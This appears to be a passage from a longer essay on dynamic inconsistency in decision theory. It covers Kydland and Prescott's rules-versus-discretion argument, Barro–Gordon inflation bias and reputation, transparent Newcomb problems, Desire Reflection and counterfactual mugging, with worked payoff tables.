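Suppose a government wants no houses built on a flood plain, but would find dams and levees worth their cost if houses were already there. Builders would stay away if they expected no protection. But they can see that the government will protect them once they have moved in, so they build, and the government then builds the dams and levees. The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) used this example in *Rules Rather than Discretion* to show how a government can abandon its own best plan, which here was to commit beforehand to building no dams. The builders act on a forecast of the government's policy, as the driver acted on a forecast of what the hitchhiker would do.

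Patents raise the same problem. Once someone has invented a product, society does best to let everyone make it, but people who expect that have less reason to invent.

Kydland and Prescott assume that everyone agrees on what society should aim for, that this aim never changes, and that policymakers know the effects of their actions. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, finds it surprising that inconsistency arises even when households are identical, including in their tastes. Kydland and Prescott contrast their case with a 1968 paper by Pollak, in which plans failed because each generation had different preferences. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written when they won the Nobel memorial prize, draws the same contrast with Strotz, who traced inconsistency to changing preferences.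 In Kydland and Prescott's work it comes from the constraints, because what a government can achieve depends on what people expect it to do.

### How a promise of zero inflation fails

Suppose employers and workers agree on wages each December, allowing for the inflation they expect in the coming year. If prices then rise faster than expected, wages buy less, labour becomes cheaper for employers, and they hire more people. Unemployment falls below its natural rate, the rate when inflation matches expectations.

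Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, explain why the people who were surprised may welcome this. Income taxes and unemployment benefits can lead people to work less than is best for them collectively, so the public also gains when a surprise raises employment. Surprise inflation also reduces the real value of government debt. They put this gain to the U.S. government in 1981 at about $10 billion for each percentage point of surprise inflation.

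They express the central bank's aim as a loss to keep as small as possible:

loss = ½ × π² − b × (π − πe)

Here π is the inflation rate in per cent, πe is the rate the public expected, and b is the value of one percentage point of surprise. The first term is the loss from inflation itself, and a negative total loss is a gain. Barro and Gordon give the first term an adjustable weight. In this example, that weight is 1 and b is 4.

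| | Bank delivers 0% | Bank delivers 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Public expects 0% | 0 | −8 |
| Public expects 4% | 16 | 8 |

The bank sets inflation after the public has agreed on wages. At that point, raising inflation slightly adds to the loss at a rate of π per percentage point and reduces it at a rate of 4 per percentage point, so the bank raises inflation until π reaches 4, whatever the public expected. People can do the same calculation, so they expect 4 per cent. Nobody is surprised, employment is no higher than usual, and the loss is 8.

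If the bank could bind itself to zero inflation before December, people would believe it and the loss would be 0. It would therefore give up anything less than 8 to bind itself. Once a trusting public had agreed on wages, the bank would give up as much to escape its promise, because breaking it would lower the loss from 0 to −8. If the bank cared more about employment, with b = 6, inflation would be 6 per cent and the loss would be 18, but employment would be no higher.

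Kydland and Prescott call the policy of 4 per cent "consistent" because it is the bank's best choice at each date if the bank will choose the same way later. It is the counterpart of Strotz's consistent planning, and it too leaves the planner worse off than precommitment would.

### Treating the forecast as settled

By January the wage contracts are signed, and the bank takes the public's expectation as given. That expectation takes the place of evidence in the model, but the bank learns nothing new from it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that the model contains no uncertainty, so people with rational expectations foresee policy perfectly. The bank can also work out in November what the public will expect and what the bank itself will do in January. Kydland and Prescott state that uncertainty is not the central issue.

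So an agent can abandon its best plan without learning anything unexpected, just by treating the forecast as settled when it chooses, even though the forecast depended on its policy. In November, the bank compares whole policies. The public will foresee any policy it adopts, so πe equals π, the second term of the formula vanishes, and zero inflation is best. In January, πe is a fixed number, and the loss is smallest when π is 4. The sum over observations has a single term here, as it did for Newcomb's closed box, and the payoff in that term depends on the policy.

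Kydland and Prescott prove the point for any two-period problem in which small changes in policy have smooth effects. The best plan accounts for how the second period's policy affects what people do in the first. A government that chooses afresh in the second period ignores this effect, because the first period is over. The two choices are the same only if the effect is zero or makes no difference to society.

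The Academy gives an example with taxes. A government that could commit to a tax policy would tax both savings and wages moderately. But once people have saved, taxing their savings can no longer discourage them from saving, so the government takes all the income from savings before it taxes wages. People foresee this and save nothing, so the government has to raise all its revenue from wages.

A bank that reasons in this way follows causal decision theory. In the table, 4 per cent inflation is better than zero by 8 in both rows, so it dominates zero as two-boxing dominates one-boxing. A bank that followed evidential decision theory and had not yet seen the wage contracts would treat its choice as evidence of what the public had forecast, so it would keep inflation at zero. If it had already read in the contracts that the public expected zero, it would choose 4 per cent, as the causal bank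 does.

Impatience doesn't explain the broken promise. The wages, the inflation and the extra employment all fall in the same year, so the bank's discount factor doesn't affect the calculation. Kydland and Prescott also deny that myopia is the cause, since their policymaker considers the whole future. In *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy*, the economist Bennett McCallum (2010) describes a different bias that does depend on impatience. He argues that impatient policymakers are tempted towards inflation because monetary policy affects output and prices after different delays. Making them more patient would reduce that bias but leave the 4 per cent in Barro and Gordon's one-year problem unchanged.

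### Rules, conservative bankers and reputation

Economists have therefore tried to change what the bank may do, who runs it, or what it loses by breaking a promise. None of these remedies is meant to change how society discounts the future.

Kydland and Prescott favoured rules. *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* explains that such proposals faced a difficulty before 1977, because a bank free to choose could always adopt whatever policy a good rule would have required. As the flood plain and inflation examples show, this reasoning misses that the public won't expect a free bank to keep to that policy. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress legislate simple rules for monetary and fiscal policy, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and that the rules take effect only after two years. With this delay, a change in the rules could not surprise people who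 had just agreed on their wages for a year.

But a simple rule may prevent the bank from responding to events. Suppose b is 2 in a calm year and 6 in a bad one, the two are equally likely, and the bank learns which it is only after the public has agreed on wages. The best policy is then one that varies with the kind of year.

| Arrangement | Inflation in a calm year | Inflation in a bad year | Average loss |
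|---|---|---|---|
| The bank chooses freely | 2% | 6% | 6 |
| Zero inflation every year | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| A banker who gives inflation five times society's weight | 0.4% | 1.2% | −0.4 |
| The best contingent rule | −2% | 2% | −2 |

Under the best rule, prices fall by 2 per cent in calm years. This does harm at the time, and the bank would rather have 2 per cent inflation. But the falls lead people to expect zero inflation on average, which lets the bank provide a useful surprise in a bad year.

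The third row of the table illustrates a proposal by the economist Kenneth Rogoff, who showed in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) that society can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. Such a banker also does what seems best each January, but has different utilities, so the public expects less inflation. In this example, the best banker puts five times as much weight on inflation as society does. A banker with a much larger weight would hardly respond to a bad year, and one with a smaller weight would cause too much inflation. In Rogoff's model the ideal weight is likewise large but finite, because a conservative banker lets employment vary too much after large supply shocks, such as a jump in the price of oil.

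An inflation target can do better than this. If society tells the bank to aim for −4 per cent, and the bank still gives weight to employment, it will choose b − 4, which is −2 per cent in a calm year and 2 per cent in a bad one, as under the best rule. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* shows more generally that a target set below the socially best rate by the amount of the bias removes the bias without making employment more variable, provided that changes in unemployment do not persist from one period to the next.

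Barro and Gordon asked whether reputation could replace such arrangements. In the earlier case where b is always 4, suppose the public believes the bank's promise as long as last year's inflation was what people had expected. If inflation was different, people expect 4 per cent for one year and then trust the bank again. By breaking a promise of zero inflation, the bank gains 8 this year and loses 8 next year. If its annual discount factor is 0.9, it values that loss at only 7.2, so it would break the promise, and the public would never have believed it.

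The bank can keep a less ambitious promise. The lowest inflation rate it can credibly promise is

4 × (1 − δ) / (1 + δ)

where δ is its discount factor. This is about 0.2 per cent if δ is 0.9, and 1.3 per cent if δ is 0.5. A longer loss of trust would strengthen the bank's promise. If the public's distrust lasted two years, a bank with a discount factor of 0.9 would expect to lose 13.7 by breaking its promise, and zero inflation would be credible.

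Barro and Gordon could not say how long people would withhold their trust. The mechanism also fails if everyone knows when the bank will make its last decision. The bank would inflate in the final year whatever it had done before, so it would have no reputation to protect in the year before that and would inflate then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

Patience helps the bank keep its promise in this version because a patient bank cares more about being trusted next year. But the bank discounts exponentially, so its inconsistency doesn't come from a change in how it weighs one year against another. If people forgot broken promises immediately, even a perfectly patient bank would choose 4 per cent inflation.

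### Evidence from independent central banks

Since the early 1990s, many governments have given their central banks more independence and a clearer duty to keep prices stable. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the reforms in New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom drew heavily on research that Kydland and Prescott started. The Academy also reports that early comparisons across countries and over time supported the prediction that such reforms would lower inflation without raising average unemployment.

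It is hard to tell how much of the fall in inflation is due to independence. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* notes that many small factors contribute to independence and that researchers have no consistent definition of it. Voters who particularly dislike inflation might demand both an independent bank and low inflation, in which case the two would go together even if independence had no effect. A 2020 Cato Institute article reports the argument that people gave central banks too much credit, because technology and globalisation were also holding prices down.

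Debelle and Fischer add that the research doesn't show that more independence is always better. Germany's Bundesbank was famous for stable prices, but it achieved them in the early 1980s and in 1993–94 through two big recessions, with a large loss of output. Debelle and Fischer find this puzzling because the bank had so much credibility. If people had believed its promises, they should have lowered their inflation expectations quickly, and inflation should have fallen with little loss of output.

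Even if independence clearly lowered inflation, that would not confirm Kydland and Prescott's explanation. An independent bank might also keep inflation low because it can refuse to print money for a government that wants to spend more before an election. *Institutions for Monetary Stability* points out that earlier studies of how to design a central bank all assumed that dynamic inconsistency was the main problem to solve.

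### Whether a bank has to give in

In lectures reviewed in Danny Reviews' *Central Banking*, Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve, judged that economists studying this temptation had worked on "either the wrong problem or a nonproblem". He also knew of no evidence that a bank with more credibility can bring inflation down with less harm to the economy. The model allows for a bank without the temptation. In the Academy's version, the inflation bias arises because policymakers aim for unemployment below the natural rate. If they aim for the natural rate, they gain nothing at the start from surprise inflation, so they choose zero inflation.

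In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), McCallum argues that even a bank that could gain from surprise inflation need not create it, because it can respond to booms and recessions without letting average inflation rise. He also doubts that contracts penalising a central bank for inflation would solve the problem if it were real, since they would only move the inconsistency from the bank to the government. The government would have to enforce the penalty, and once wages were fixed it would have the same reason to want inflation as the bank.

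Other economists reply that a bank without binding rules can't follow a policy of zero inflation, because nobody would believe it. McCallum (2004), in *The 2004 Nobel Prize in Economics*, answers that this assumes people forecast correctly as soon as the policy changes. He thinks they will learn from what the bank does. Suppose the bank delivers zero inflation while the public still expects 4 per cent. Its loss that year is 16 instead of 8. If people then come to expect zero, the bank avoids a loss of 8 in every later year, so a fairly patient bank soon makes up for the extra loss in the first year.

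This explains how a bank could earn trust, but each January it could still gain 8 by betraying that trust. McCallum (2003), in *Misconceptions Regarding Rules vs. Discretion for Monetary Policy*, recommends that the bank treat policy as a continuing process instead of choosing afresh every January. McCallum adopts the economist Michael Woodford's idea of choosing a rule in a "timeless" way. The bank may revise its rule when it learns more about the economy, but it must not design the new rule to exploit the expectations people hold at that time. This is close to updateless choice, since the bank keeps to its policy even after the public has formed its expectations.

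McCallum and Nelson (2004), in *Timeless Perspectives vs. Discretionary Monetary Policy In Forward-Looking Models*, found that timeless policy did at least as well on average as period-by-period choice in every case they examined. A defender of period-by-period choice can accept this result, because the average over all periods includes the benefit of being trusted. In January the bank already has that benefit, whether or not it keeps its promise.

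## Transparent Newcomb: choosing after seeing what was predicted

In Newcomb's problem with open boxes, an agent chooses after seeing what was predicted, like a central bank that has already read the public's forecast in the wage contracts. A small box holds $1,000, and a large one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Before the agent arrives, a predictor puts the million in the large box if it expects that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the large box full. Its forecast is right 99 per cent of the time, whatever the agent's policy. The agent looks into both boxes and then takes either both or only the large one.

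Judged ex ante, leaving the $1,000 is by far the better response to a full box:

leave the $1,000 if the large box is full, take it if empty = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010

always take both = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

But an agent that sees the million in the large box can have either $1,000,000 or $1,001,000. CDT and EDT agents both take the extra $1,000, just as both refuse to pay the hitchhiker's driver. Leaving the $1,000 can't affect the prediction, and it gives them no further evidence of the million because they can already see it. The predictor foresees this choice, so agents of both kinds nearly always find the large box empty.

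As with the hitchhiker, the agent's utilities stay fixed while its policy affects what it is likely to see. But nobody has rescued this agent and it has made no promises, so gratitude and honesty can't explain why leaving the money seems right.

### What exactly the predictor forecasts

The case goes back to Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) quotes their version, in which the subject takes whatever is in the closed box, learns what it is, and then decides whether to take the $1,000 as well.

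The original rule fills the large box for people who will take only that box. This rule no longer works for everyone once the subject can see whether the box is full before choosing. Suppose he will take both boxes if the large one is full, and only the large one if it is empty. Any forecast of his choice will then be wrong. If he will instead take only the large box when it is full and both when it is empty, either forecast would come true, and the rule doesn't determine which one the predictor should make.

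Gary Drescher avoided this difficulty in his 2006 book *Good and Real*. His predictor forecasts only what the agent would do on seeing the million, the rule used above. Other policies do better under other rules. The forum post *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* compares predictors that simulate the agent in front of a full box, an empty box, or both. The table gives the expected payoff of each policy if each forecast is 99 per cent accurate. In the last column, the predictor fills the box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 whether the box is full or empty.

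| Policy | Forecasts the response to a full box | Forecasts the response to an empty box | Forecasts both responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always leave the $1,000 | 990,000 | 990,000 | 990,000 |
| Leave it only if the large box is full | 990,010 | 10,990 | 10,990 |
| Leave it only if the large box is empty | 10,010 | 990,990 | 10,010 |
| Always take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |

If the predictor forecasts the response to an empty box, the best policy is to take both boxes when the large one is full and to leave the $1,000 when it is empty. One time in a hundred, an agent with this policy finds the large box empty and gets nothing. Anyone who recommends acting on the best ex ante policy must also accept this outcome. Under all three rules, an agent that has already looked would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking only the large one.

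*Open Box Newcomb's Problem* points out that if the predictor can't be wrong, an agent who sees a full box can only leave the $1,000, so there is nothing to decide. If the predictor is 99 per cent accurate, both choices remain possible.

*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* also tentatively suggests a way for CDT and EDT agents to get the million. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent can't be sure that it isn't a simulation. If there is one simulation for each state of the large box, the agent might assign a probability of two-thirds to being simulated. In that case, leaving the $1,000 would help cause the real agent to receive the million. The argument works only if the agent cares what its real counterpart gets and the simulations can't tell that they are simulations. If the predictor relied on a psychological profile instead, the agent would have no such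 reason to leave the $1,000.

### Paying not to look

A CDT agent takes both boxes whether they are open or closed. An EDT agent takes only one if they are closed but both if they are open, so it has a reason to avoid looking inside.

Suppose the large box has a lid that the agent may lift before choosing. The predictor has forecast which boxes the agent will end up taking, and is right 99 per cent of the time whether or not the agent looks. An EDT agent that leaves the lid shut will take only the large box, and expects $990,000. It knows that after looking it would take both boxes whatever it saw, so it expects only $11,000 if it looks. It would therefore pay up to $979,000 to keep the lid shut, even though lifting the lid doesn't change what is in the boxes. A CDT agent would take both boxes either way, so it would pay nothing to avoid looking.

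If an EDT agent can't avoid looking, it can pay to bind itself. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* considers an agent that puts $1,001 in escrow before it looks and gets it back only if it leaves the $1,000. Taking the $1,000 would then leave the agent $1 worse off, so it would leave the $1,000 behind. If the predictor foresees the arrangement, an EDT agent values it at up to $979,000, even after the predictor has filled the box.

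This seems to contradict Good's theorem that free information never has negative value. In the proof, an agent that looks can still do what it would have done without looking, which gives the same expected utility as not looking. If an observation reveals a better action, switching to it raises the expected utility given that observation, so looking can't lower the total.

The last step assumes that switching doesn't change how likely each observation is. With the boxes, switching from one box to both adds $1,000 whether the large box is full or empty. But an EDT agent calculates that switching also lowers the chance of finding the large box full from 0.99 to 0.01, which reduces the expected payoff by far more than $1,000. Good's theorem requires that looking change nothing that affects the payoffs. Looking inside the box meets this requirement if only causes count. But an EDT agent also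 counts evidence, and if it would take both boxes after looking, its decision to look is evidence that the large box is empty.

Good news and bad news can both harm an EDT agent in this way. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) describes a gambler, Mary, who bets on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees win 90 per cent of the games. A bet on the Yankees gains $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox gains $2 or loses $1. Mary would normally bet on the Yankees and make an average of 70 cents a game. But before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it.

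Whether Mary hears that she will win or lose, she prefers to bet on the Red Sox, because winning that bet pays $2 and losing it costs only $1. As an EDT agent, she therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game, so she should be willing to pay up to $1.40 a game not to hear the announcements. A CDT agent who considers only which team is likely to win keeps betting on the Yankees, although Arntzenius has to assume that this agent has no prior opinion about which bet he will place.

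### Desire Reflection

Arntzenius thinks an agent shouldn't be able to foresee such changes of mind. He proposes a principle called Desire Reflection, on which the present desirability of something should equal its expected future desirability:

desirability of X now = expected desirability of X later

The principle allows people to foresee that their tastes will change. Someone can prefer the taste of bananas today and know that she will prefer the taste of oranges tomorrow. But if she knows that tomorrow morning she will prefer an orange for that day's lunch, she violates the principle by preferring now to have a banana for that lunch. The hyperbolic discounter and the young nobleman both violate it if they foresee their own reversals.

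Arntzenius supports the principle with an example of someone who pays 10 cents today to have coffee instead of orange juice in two days, then pays another 10 cents tomorrow to switch back. He concedes that a person who foresaw the second payment could avoid the first, but he still finds such foreseeable switches worrying.

Arntzenius's case against EDT needs only a weaker principle, that updating on evidence should not by itself cause violations of Desire Reflection. The discounter and the nobleman don't violate this principle, because learning isn't what changes their minds. To defend it, Arntzenius imagines a friend who starts with the same utilities and credences as the agent, then learns something he can't reveal but can use to advise the agent. Arntzenius thinks the agent should clearly take his advice. A future self who differs only in having learned more is in the friend's position,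 so the agent should trust her judgement too.

In his main example, Mary faces a small version of Newcomb's problem with two closed boxes. The first holds $1. The second holds $10 if the predictor expected her to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. The predictor is right 90 per cent of the time. Under EDT, taking only the second box is worth 0.9 × $10 = $9, and taking both is worth 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $11 = $2.

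Mary types her choice into a computer. Before anyone reads it, she sees what is in the boxes, and by then she is no longer certain what she typed. If the large box is empty, taking both boxes is worth $1 and taking only the large box is worth $0. If the large box holds $10, taking both is worth $11 and taking only the large box is worth $10. So whatever she sees, she will hope that she typed "both", and she already knew this when she preferred to take only the large box.

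If she was 90 per cent confident that she would take only the large box, her credence that it held $10 was 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This gives the expected later values below.

| Choice | EDT value beforehand | Later value if the large box is empty | Later value if it holds $10 | Expected later value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large box only | 9 | 0 | 10 | 8.2 |
| Both boxes | 2 | 1 | 11 | 9.2 |

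The values in the before and after columns differ because they are calculated with different probabilities. Under EDT, Mary calculates the present value of taking both boxes by weighting each possible observation by its probability given that she takes both. She calculates the expected later value by weighting each observation by its overall probability, which is 0.82 for a full box. A person's expected future credence in a claim should equal her present credence in it, but as Arntzenius observes, this doesn't generally hold for conditional credences.

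CDT avoids the mismatch because, from the start, it uses Mary's overall credence that the large box holds $10. If that credence is q, taking only the large box is worth 10q and taking both is worth 10q + 1. Learning changes only q, and the expected future value of q is its present value. Arntzenius proves that CDT also avoids the mismatch whenever an act, together with the causal facts about the world, fixes either the outcome or the chances of each outcome. But a CDT agent would still bind itself to taking one box before the forecast and regret this later, so satisfying the principle doesn't make the agent keep to its plans.

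CDT can also lead to foreseeable regret. Arntzenius describes Johnny, who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He values pressing it at 10 if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing it at 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01, so the expected value of pressing under CDT is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. But he thinks that 90 per cent of people who would press the button are psychopaths. Once he decides to press it, his credence rises to 0.9, the expected value falls to −89, and he regrets his decision. If he decides not to press it, he becomes confident that he isn't a psychopath and regrets that decision too. Arntzenius takes this as a serious objection to standard CDT and revises the theory so that deliberation ends only when the agent's credences about its own acts are stable.

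In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (2012), the philosopher James Joyce argues that an agent may rationally choose something she knows she will regret, as long as it maximises causal expected utility and her credences reflect all her evidence about what her acts are likely to cause. His earlier *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009) distinguishes a strict rule against choosing what one will regret from a weaker rule that applies only if some other option would bring no regret. Johnny has no such option, so the weaker rule doesn't apply to him.

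### A lottery ticket and a suit of armour

A lottery provides a simpler objection to Desire Reflection. In Schwarz's *Desire Reflection* (2008), Mary can buy a $1 ticket that gives her an even chance of winning $1,000. Because of an administrative error, she also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning without a ticket. Buying has an expected value of $499 and not buying has an expected value of 10 cents, so she buys. Later she forgets whether she bought a ticket, and then learns whether she won. Whether she won or lost, she hopes she didn't buy one, because she would then have $1 more.

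Mary knew all along that she would end up hoping she hadn't bought the ticket, yet buying it was plainly sensible. Not buying has a present value of 10 cents, but if she is confident that she will buy, the expected later value of not buying is about $500. Schwarz concludes that it is fine to do something even if you are certain to hope later that you didn't.

Schwarz thinks a different principle is sound: if an agent supposes that she will later value something at a given amount, it should be worth that amount to her now on that supposition. In the lottery, Mary will value not having bought a ticket at $1,000 only if she wins. Winning without a ticket is worth $1,000 to her now, so the two values agree. Schwarz sketches a proof that anyone whose present beliefs properly reflect her expected future beliefs will satisfy this principle, so EDT agents can satisfy it too.

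A defender of Arntzenius could answer that buying a ticket affects whether Mary wins, but typing a choice doesn't affect what is in the boxes. The defender could then restrict the principle to information about things the choice can't affect, which would exclude the lottery and still count against EDT in the box case. But an EDT agent has no obvious reason to accept this restriction, since under EDT it doesn't matter whether a choice causes an outcome or merely indicates it.

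Schwarz later defended a related principle in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*: someone who would prefer A to B on every possible answer to a question should prefer A to B without knowing the answer. The principle fails if "prefer" means "would be happier to learn", as the lottery shows, but Schwarz finds it plausible if "prefer" means "regard as more worth choosing".

He connects this rule to dynamic consistency. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem registers a choice, learns what is in the large box, and may then switch for a small fee. An EDT agent would most like to choose only the large box and not switch. But once it learns what is in the box, it will pay the fee and take both, so it can't carry out the plan it likes best.

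The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, replies with the example of a soldier who can spend his money on armour or on drink before a battle. Armour would greatly improve his chances of surviving, so he should buy it. But if a time-traveller first tells him that he will die, armour seems a waste of money, and if the time-traveller tells him that he will survive, he seems not to need it. Ahmed concludes that the soldier should prefer drink whichever he is told, but should buy armour if he is told neither.

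Schwarz doesn't accept that the soldier should prefer drink after hearing either answer. If the soldier hears that he will die and then buys drink, he should suspect that he will die from a blow that armour would have stopped. If he hears that he will survive and then buys armour, he may well owe his survival to it. Schwarz expects people's intuitions about the soldier to divide as they do about Newcomb's problem. If so, the example won't persuade anyone who doesn't already favour EDT.

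Even if EDT is wrong to change its answer when the boxes are open, this doesn't show which answer it should give in both versions. Greene discusses a similar principle from Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, on which people should choose whatever they know they would regard as best with full information. He notes that a theory could satisfy this principle by recommending either one box in both versions or two boxes in both.

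### Whether leaving the $1,000 is absurd

When the large box is closed, an agent that leaves the $1,000 can at least take its choice as evidence that the million is inside. When both boxes are open, the agent already sees the million and will keep it whatever it does. It wants the $1,000 too and would get nothing in exchange for leaving it, and Arntzenius calls people who leave it insane.

He also uses them to answer an old objection to CDT, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Followers of EDT can ask this because they usually end up richer than CDT agents when Newcomb's boxes are closed. But when the boxes are open, the people he calls insane end up richer than followers of either theory. Everyone can foresee this, and Arntzenius thinks it hardly shows that they are more rational.

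Greene agrees that the success of EDT agents doesn't vindicate their theory, because they do badly with open boxes. But he concludes that decision theorists should look for a theory that succeeds in both versions. He compares this to testing a medicine, where the tester varies the treatment and measures the result. He thinks an agent's rationality should help it get what it wants, so the most rational agents are those who tend to do best once differences in belief, ability and luck have been removed.

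Whether people who take the $1,000 end up richer depends on what the tester varies. If he keeps the box full and varies only whether people take the $1,000, those who take it always end up $1,000 richer than those who leave it. The same is true if he keeps the box empty. If he instead varies people's decision theories before the predictor makes its forecast, those whose theory requires leaving the $1,000 will usually find a million in the box. Greene thinks people who disagree about Newcomb's problem disagree about which of these tests measures rationality.

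A defender of CDT will say that it is unfair to judge the theories by comparing people who found a million with people who found an empty box. Gibbard and Harper say that the predictor rewards irrationality. Greene answers that, like the hitchhiker's driver, it rewards only a predicted act. By contrast, Greene agrees that a demon who killed everyone who followed CDT wouldn't count against CDT, just as a drug trial would show nothing if someone poisoned all the patients who took the drug.

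Greene's test can favour an act that is correlated with a bad outcome. In a standard example, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Neither a person's choice nor her decision theory affects whether she has the lesion, so by his test, someone who enjoys smoking should smoke.

Greene finds the existing theories of this kind unsatisfactory. Under McClennen's resolute choice, a person should keep a resolution she has made, but someone who first hears of the predictor when she sees the boxes has had no chance to make one. The philosopher Christopher Meacham proposed that people should follow the policy they would have bound themselves to given their initial credences, those they held before they had any evidence. On a causal reading of this proposal, the best policy depends on the initial probability that the prediction had not yet been made. With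 a nearly perfect predictor and the usual sums, one-boxing is best only if that probability was above about 0.001. Greene doubts that anyone can say what it was, and suggests that functional decision theory may avoid the problem.

Greene's own test also has a limit. Suppose the predictor filled the large box before the agent was born. The ex ante values are still 990,010 for leaving the $1,000 when the box is full and 11,000 for always taking both, but no decision theory the agent adopts can now affect what is in the box. Greene says that a test of such agents would measure whatever produced them, not how rationally they decide. His causal argument from success therefore gives this agent no reason to leave the $1,000. An agent that follows functional decision theory would still leave it, because that theory doesn't require the agent's decision to cause the forecast.

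## Counterfactual mugging: being asked to pay after losing a coin toss

An agent that leaves the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem with open boxes can at least see the million dollars it will keep. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) describes an agent that would pay and get nothing in return.

An honest predictor, which Nesov calls Omega, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first hears about the arrangement when Omega tells it that the coin has landed tails.

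If the forecast is always right, the two policies have these values ex ante:

pay on tails = ½ × (−100) + ½ × 10,000 = 4,950

refuse on tails = ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0

Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, paying is worth −100 and refusing 0, though it values each dollar as before. Paying is the better policy before the toss if the predictor is right more than 50.5 per cent of the time.

Nesov rules out some easy reasons for paying. The agent didn't know about the deal in advance, so it couldn't have agreed to forfeit $1,000 to a third party unless it paid. It will also never meet the predictor again. On one interpretation of quantum physics, every possible outcome occurs in some world, so the agent might pay for the sake of versions of itself that saw heads. Nesov therefore assumes that the coin lands tails in nearly all of these worlds.

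### A benefit that never arrives

A hitchhiker who reaches the city almost certainly got there because she would pay, but in counterfactual mugging the agent has an even chance of seeing tails whatever its policy.

| | Hitchhiker | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of facing the request if the policy is to pay | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Chance of facing the request if the policy is to refuse | 0.01 | 0.5 |
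| Ex ante advantage of paying | $979,010 | $4,950 |
| Cost of paying when the time comes | $1,000 | $100 |
| What a payer has already received | Her life | Nothing |

Counterfactual mugging has the same structure as the case of the neighbour who would lend her spare umbrella only to someone who would have lent her one. The $10,000 payoff after heads depends on what the agent would do after tails, but the agent leaves that payoff out of its calculation when it conditions on tails.

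If 1,000 agents face this deal and all of them would pay, about 500 gain $10,000 and about 500 lose $100, so they gain about $4,950 on average. But an agent that sees tails is in the losing half, and paying won't change that.

One reader of Nesov's post offers a more familiar case. A lottery has two $100 tickets left, one of which will win $10,000. A man is out when the sellers call, so his friend Bob buys one for him. Bob picks the losing ticket and asks for his $100 back. Some readers thought the man should repay him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when Bob bought it. Others replied that the man has a friendship to protect and wants Bob to do such favours again. It is also unclear whether Bob would have kept a winning ticket for himself if he had thought the man wouldn't repay him. That people would repay Bob is therefore poor evidence about whether to pay the predictor, just as gratitude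 complicates the hitchhiker's case.

### Before the scan, after the scan and after the toss

abramdemski and JoshuaFox suppose that the predictor scans the agent in detail and later runs a simulation of it. Suppose the scan comes before the toss, and that someone offers the agent a chance to commit itself at each stage. The table shows how much better or worse it is to commit to paying than to refusing, as a CDT agent and an EDT agent would calculate it.

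| Time of commitment | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | +4,950 | +4,950 |
| After the scan, before news of the toss | −50 | +4,950 |
| After news of tails | −100 | −100 |

Before the scan, a CDT agent's commitment will affect what the predictor finds, so the agent commits to paying. After the scan, it can no longer affect the forecast. If q is its credence that the predictor expects it to pay, the values are:

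commit to paying = ½ × (−100) + ½ × q × 10,000

commit to refusing = ½ × q × 10,000

Refusing is better by $50 whatever q is. Before the scan, the agent would have paid up to $4,950 to commit itself to paying, but it would now pay up to $50 to be released from that commitment.

An EDT agent still commits to paying at this stage, because its choice is evidence of what the scan revealed. abramdemski and JoshuaFox note that this correlation is a usual assumption of the problem and isn't guaranteed by EDT. The agent changes its mind when it learns that the coin landed tails. Its choice is still evidence about the forecast, but the forecast no longer affects how much money it gets.

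The CDT agent changes its mind because it has lost its causal influence over the forecast. It has had no surprising news, since it knew the scan was coming and its credence in tails is still one half. The EDT agent, by contrast, changes its mind because of what it learns.

Suppose that after the scan, but before anyone looks at the coin, each agent can instruct its bank to pay the predictor $100 if the coin landed tails. Only the EDT agent gives the instruction. Not knowing the result is enough to keep the EDT agent to its plan, but it makes no difference to the CDT agent.

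Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give an example with no coin and nothing to observe. Two identical programs play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A programmer who writes the code before it is copied determines both moves, so she should make the program cooperate. If she can edit only one program after the copying, CDT recommends making that one defect. If the other cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1. By then she has lost her influence over the other program, but she has learned nothing about what either will do.

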